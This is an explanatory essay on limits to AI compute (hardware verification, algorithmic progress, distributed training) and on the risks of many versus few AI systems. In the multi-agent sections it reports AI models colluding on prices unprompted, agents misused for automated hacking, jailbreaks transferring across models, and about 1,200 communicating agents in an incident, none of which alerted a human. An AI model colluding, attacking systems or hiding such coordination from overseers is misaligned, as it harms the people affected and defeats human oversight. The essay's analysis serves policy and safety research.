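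A computer working at the running limit of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second performs 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 116 days. Nvidia's H100 chip, common in data centres since 2023, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so reaching the running limit takes about 100,000 of them.

The running limit is generous. A model that uses a trillion weights for each fragment of a word needs about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per fragment. At 50 fragments a second, which is faster than anyone can read, the limit would allow a million copies to work together. That is enough for Amodei's "country of geniuses", so the limit would do little to stop a company from gaining a lead by using many copies. It would mostly stop a system from growing well beyond that size.

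The training limit would have more effect. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, and the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. The biggest models of 2026 have probably reached or passed 10<sup>27</sup>, though their makers don't publish the figures. The limit allowed some growth when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, but it would now nearly freeze the size of training runs.

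MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times as much computation as the treaty would allow. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban, and people could keep using existing AI systems judged to be safe. Aguirre wants to allow strong AI tools that fall short of superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues think nobody knows where the danger begins, so they would set the limit well below what it takes to train today's models.

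Existing laws also set compute thresholds above which developers take on extra duties, but these laws don't limit how large a model a developer may train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Rule | Training compute | Time needed at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | Above the line |
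|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2.8 hours | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 28 hours | Extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 11.6 days | Extra duties |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 116 days | Forbidden |

A compute threshold that only triggers legal duties can be rough. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. But a cap set at the wrong level would either prohibit something useful or permit something dangerous, and compute is only an indirect measure of usefulness and danger.

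### How inspectors would check a cap

Governments can enforce limits on chips more easily than limits on software, which anyone can copy and send abroad in seconds. They could begin by requiring the few manufacturers to report every advanced chip they sell, and buyers to report every resale. An inspector could then visit a data centre and check the number of chips against the records. Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Colossus, with about 200,000 chips, used about 300 megawatts in 2025, so 100,000 chips of that kind would need around 150 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use.

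Records tell an inspector where chips are supposed to be, not what they are doing. Aguirre would therefore build some checks into the chips, much as phone makers build in locks that make a stolen phone useless. Each chip would hold a secret key that it could use to sign messages, which would make several controls possible:

- **Location.** A station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, light could have covered at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres.
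- **Connections.** The chip communicates only with chips on an approved list. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so this limits the size of a run.
- **Metering.** The chip performs a fixed number of operations and then stops until it receives permission for more.
- **Proof of training.** The chips produce a signed record of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

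Inspectors could use these signals to check compliance without seeing a company's data or models. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that only a few large companies would have to cooperate. That may be optimistic, because the owners of millions of chips already in use would have to accept new software, and a determined government could try to break the locks on chips it holds.

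Smuggling is a problem too. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is only about 5,000 chips, a twentieth of what a system needs to reach Aguirre's running limit. Smugglers could undermine MIRI's limit far more easily than Aguirre's.

A single H100 chip running all year at 40% of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A secret project would therefore need about 80,000 of them to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year, but only about 80 to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A stricter cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors must then look for much smaller clusters, not just a handful of giant data centres. Scher and colleagues account for this by requiring monitoring of any cluster with more computing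 power than 16 H100s.

### Better algorithms

A fixed cap on compute gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. After two years, a training run at a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would achieve what used to take 9 × 10<sup>27</sup>. To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

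The example is realistic. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 for image recognition and says a limit would not stay useful for very long at such a rate. At a factor of three, a training run within MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would match a 10<sup>27</sup> run today after a little more than six years.

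AI-driven research could make this much worse. If methods improved 2.5 times as fast, the low end of Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, two years would bring as much progress as five did before. The same cap would then permit 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times as much instead of nine. A cap is therefore least durable in the situation people most want it for, unless it also prevents companies from automating their research. The cap would slow that research somewhat by limiting the largest experiments, but many small experiments would still be legal.

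A company that has reached its training limit can also get better results by using more compute to run the finished model, because recent models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. This is one reason to limit the compute used to run models as well. Regulators would also have to decide whether the compute spent on a large "teacher" model counts towards the training limit for a smaller model trained on its outputs.

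Scher and colleagues would also ban research on more efficient methods. That closes the gap in principle, but inspecting chips would not reveal such research. Enforcing the ban would mean questioning researchers, protecting whistleblowers and restricting what scientists may publish, which many people would find harder to accept than a meter in a chip. The alternative is to lower the cap regularly, which would restrict smaller companies and eventually ordinary computers. Aguirre acknowledges this problem and cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, a $1 billion cluster would cost about $170 million after five years.

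### Training over many sites

A developer could try to escape a cap by spreading a training run over many places. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results after every small step. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments, this worked about as well as exchanging results after every step, with 500 times less communication. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights using computers on three continents.

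The Prime Intellect run used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, so it doesn't show that anyone could secretly train a leading model this way. A developer would need about 5,000 sites, each too small for MIRI's monitoring, to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year. Those sites would hold about 80,000 chips in total, and somebody would notice that many missing. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year would take only five such sites.

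A company working openly can spread its work across sites much more easily than a secret one, since it can run fast cables between a few very large data centres. Counting all the operations used to make a model, wherever they run, is enough to cover this case. The chip's own record of training would help because it is tied to the model rather than to a building. The approved list of connections would help less against methods like DiLoCo, which need only occasional contact between sites.

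### Whom a cap would protect

A cap in its simplest form would let rivals catch up with today's leaders, although critics object that it would entrench them. Suppose the cap is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the leader has already trained a model with that much computation while a rival has used 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The rival could still quadruple its training run, but the leader could not increase its own.

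The objection is much stronger when existing models already exceed the cap. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using systems trained with far more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but newcomers could not legally train an equal until algorithms improved enough to do it under the cap, and the treaty is meant to prevent that improvement. Until then, the makers of the existing systems would keep the market. Governments could avoid this by requiring companies to retire those models or share them, but retiring them would take away tools that more than a billion people use, and sharing them would make them impossible to recall.

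A uniform cap on compute would also make secret methods more valuable. If every company may use the same amount, the one with the most efficient algorithms gets ahead, which gives it a strong reason to stop publishing them. The leading companies would start with an advantage because their own AI already helps them find such algorithms. A cap on each system would also still let its owner train several. Preventing that would require a separate limit on how many chips one owner may control, and governments are unlikely to impose that limit on companies they regard as national champions.

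Countries would face the same problem. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would first have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other's compliance. A government that was behind might welcome a freeze on the leader, or suspect that the leader wanted to make its advantage permanent. Threats of sabotage could push both governments towards an agreement, but they would still have to decide where to set the limit.

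Someone would also have to control the permissions that keep the chips running. Aguirre writes that by default this would be the company that sold them. Since a few companies design most advanced chips, one of them, or the government it answers to, could switch off much of the world's AI and leave its own running. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several parties, such as any four of seven, before a chip may continue. This would keep one party from acting alone, but four parties acting together could still refuse to sign for everyone else's chips.

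## Are many AI systems safer than one?

A cap on computing power would probably leave the world with several AI systems of roughly equal strength. Opponents of concentrated power would welcome that, while people who fear misuse would see more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose there are ten systems, each with a 10% chance of failing badly. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Ten systems are far safer than one if the working systems can stop the others, so that a disaster requires all ten to fail, but far more dangerous if one failure is enough to cause a disaster.

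If all ten have the same flaw, they fail together or not at all, and both figures return to about 10%. Real systems probably lie somewhere in between. In the table, each system still has a 10% chance of failing, but part of that chance comes from a shared flaw that makes all ten fail at once.

| Chance of a failure that all ten share | All ten fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
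| 1% | 1% | 62% |
| 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Adding a 1% chance of a failure that hits every system at once makes total failure about a hundred million times more likely. Using ten systems is still about ten times safer than relying on one, but anyone who just multiplies the ten probabilities together will hugely overestimate the protection. The shared risk hardly changes the chance that at least one system fails.

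The number of systems also doesn't show how often people use each one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a very small failure rate can produce many failures over millions of uses. At one serious failure per million uses, a single model would fail about ten times in ten million uses. Having only one system therefore doesn't prevent disasters that need only one failure, though its owner can correct every copy after the first failure, if people survive it.

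### Hacking with cheap models

Hacking provides the best evidence so far of what happens when many people can attack with capable AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against governments, police and other critical services around the world. The FBI named no victims, but *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving such tools.

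The best-known tool, ARTEX, is scaffolding that AI agents use for hacking. The agents scan a target, alter requests that fail and try new passwords faster than a person could. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these attacks exploit several small configuration mistakes in sequence until the attacker has administrator control.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX came out in July as an open-source tool for testing defences, and that people were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool left GitHub. Some belong to researchers, but withdrawing the original did not stop copies from spreading. Withdrawing a model with open weights would not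 stop its copies from spreading either.

Keeping weights closed would not fully prevent misuse, because resellers can supply access to closed models too, though a company can cut off a reseller it discovers. Uren (2026) argued in June that open-weight models had caught up with the leading ones, so it was too late to keep their hacking abilities from malicious users. Barry measured a delay of six or seven months, which suggests that open-weight models had not quite caught up. That delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing the flaws that the best closed models find.

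None of these attacks yet resembles the black ball in Bostrom's urn. The NCSC says that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the present tools are easy to detect. People also still choose the targets. The attacks support the case for fewer holders, because easy access has made them more common, but they are weak evidence about technologies such as engineered viruses, where a single success could cause a catastrophe.

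### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use AI very cheaply too. In a British government trial described in *When AI leaves the lab*, models spent a month looking for weaknesses across nine government organisations, at a cost of £13,000, or about £1,400 per organisation. The models traced flaws from one service into another, which traditional scanners can't do. Staff fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The £13,000 covered the models but not the people who had to check and repair what the models found.

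Software makers are also repairing flaws at a high rate. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, still expects AI to help attackers more for now. His reasons, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), are that an attacking agent can see at once whether an attack worked and loses little if it failed. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it works on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

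The FBI, by contrast, wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. The two agencies' advice is compatible for actions that are easy to undo. But as attackers get faster, defenders will have reason to automate more decisions.

The balance between attackers and defenders may improve with time, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because one repair to shared software protects everyone who installs it, but not everyone does. If 1,000 organisations each have a 99% chance of being up to date, about ten are still exposed, and an AI agent can easily try to break into all 1,000. Giving everybody a powerful AI system will not protect a small hospital that has nobody to install the repairs.

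### Different companies, similar mistakes

AI systems are unlikely to fail independently if they differ only in who owns them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models made somewhat more similar mistakes when they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

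Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75<sup>20</sup>) if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the gap overstates the models' shared errors. But a good applicant whom one model underrates would have less to gain from applying elsewhere.

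*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Part of this correlation is no cause for alarm, because an event that surprises one good forecaster usually surprises the others. Other likely causes include training on much of the same internet text, similar training on human feedback, and the transformer design that all three companies use.

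Programming gives better evidence, since the right answer doesn't depend on luck. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote helped less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. For example, if each program failed 10% of the time, independent failures would make the majority wrong about 0.9% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the majority would still be wrong more than 5% of the time.

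Programs written by people have the same weakness, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites a classic 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program can fail together.

Having many AI systems may add less safety if they share weaknesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that prompts that get round one model's safeguards often work on others. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. This could be because the models were similar or because the tests were similarly careless, but either would make the companies' failures less independent.

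Using models from more companies may do little to prevent shared errors. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. Choosing weaker models to get more variety would also have a drawback. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models.

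The same similarity makes AI systems worse at overseeing each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. All of these tests involve ordinary errors, and nobody knows how often AI systems would share the severe failures that people fear. Even so, the first row of the table is hard to defend as a description of real AI systems.

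### Systems that work together

Several systems can also cause a disaster together even if each would be safe alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which Lewis Hammond and colleagues wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when systems want the same result but get in each other's way. Two self-driving cars that meet on a narrow road will collide if one keeps left, as in Britain, and the other keeps right, as in France. Conflict occurs when systems have different goals, for instance if two armies' systems escalate a crisis that neither government wanted. Collusion occurs when systems cooperate although people needed them to compete or check one another.

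AI systems can collude without a secret plan. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had AI models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models arrived at prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

Some people who favour having many AI systems hope that the systems will restrain one another like the branches of the American government. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers the objection that AI systems might respect such checks among themselves but still treat people as an unchecked government would. Something similar happened among humans in 1215, when the English barons forced King John to accept limits on his power over them, which did very little for the serfs on their land.

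Still, a conspiracy among different systems could be hard to keep secret, because one informer can expose it. If each of ten systems had an independent 20% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that at least one would report it would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. Copies of one model offer much less of this protection, and none of the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated in the July incident tried to alert a human.

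In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that AGI first appears as a group of limited agents with complementary skills. Together, the agents could do what none can do alone, so testing each one separately would miss the group's abilities. The researchers propose letting agents trade in controlled virtual markets that restrict contact with the outside economy, keep records for auditors to inspect, and give agents reputations they can lose.

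This group of agents resembles Drexler's collection of services, but it loses much of that design's safety if the agents pass work to one another without waiting for people to decide.

### Competition and caution

The model of ten systems assumes that competition doesn't make any of them less reliable. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race in which each team can improve its chance of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. Better information about everyone's progress can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. This complicates plans that rely on states watching each other's projects.

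Suppose competition between the developers of ten systems raises each system's chance of failure from 10% to 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails rises from 65% to 89%. If the systems share all their flaws, the chance that all ten fail is 20%, compared with 10% for one carefully built system. Enough competition could therefore make many systems more dangerous than one, even if a disaster requires all of them to fail. However, a developer without competitors might also be careless.

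### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system fails, colludes or seeks power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money is why companies mostly make what people want.

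If AI does that work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Wages fall, so people have less to spend and strikes become less effective. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines replace soldiers, governments need their citizens less, as Hadshar also argues. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human approval for its investments may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

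People might at first grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford basic necessities.

One objection is that people could use one institution to correct another, for example by having a government tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same problem would then arise with the government, because citizens would depend on it and it would no longer depend on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government first, as tobacco companies did for decades.

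Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its user asks, so alignment alone would not prevent the outcome. Dividing the systems among more companies could make the outcome worse, since each company would have more competitors to keep up with and none could stop the process alone. A single world authority could stop the process if it wanted to.

How likely this is depends on how far and how fast AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Evidence of slow adoption outside the AI companies is another reason for doubt, though people inside them have already handed over much of the work and most of the routine checking to AI.

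It also matters whether people could take their influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate decisions are not permanently disempowered as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A ministry could test this by running without its AI systems for a week. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of influence.

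### Replies and shared safeguards

Supporters of many systems, such as Naam, accept some of these dangers but consider concentrated power worse. They can also point out that a shared flaw is no argument for a single system. If each of ten systems is as reliable as the single one would have been, the chance that all ten fail together is no higher than the chance that the single one fails.

They can add that a perfectly obedient AI would not make the world safe either. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects), Drexler argues that the people who deploy AI may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious, so safety requires defences that work against badly built or badly used systems. Buterin's defensive technologies would serve the same purpose. This is a good reply for threats people know how to resist, such as most of this autumn's attacks, but it is a poor reason to release a dangerous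 system before the defences against it exist.

Both sides could support measuring how similar AI systems are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate diversity. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends audits of how groups of models fail together, much as financial regulators look for risks that many banks share. Auditors could also test groups of agents for collusion, the subject of *Colosseum* (2026). These measures don't require releasing a model's weights or giving anyone new abilities. Helping hospitals and local governments with security repairs doesn't require that either, and it would be useful however many companies build AI.

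The two sides may also disagree less about particular abilities than about AI in general. Finding software flaws is useful to anyone who has to repair them, so wide access to that ability has large benefits even though it also enables attacks. Very few people need help designing a biological virus, so restricting that ability would not affect most users. Supporters of wide access could accept this restriction, and those who want only a few holders could accept wide access to many other abilities. But one general model may have both abilities, and if its weights are open, users may be able to restore a dangerous ability that the developer removed.
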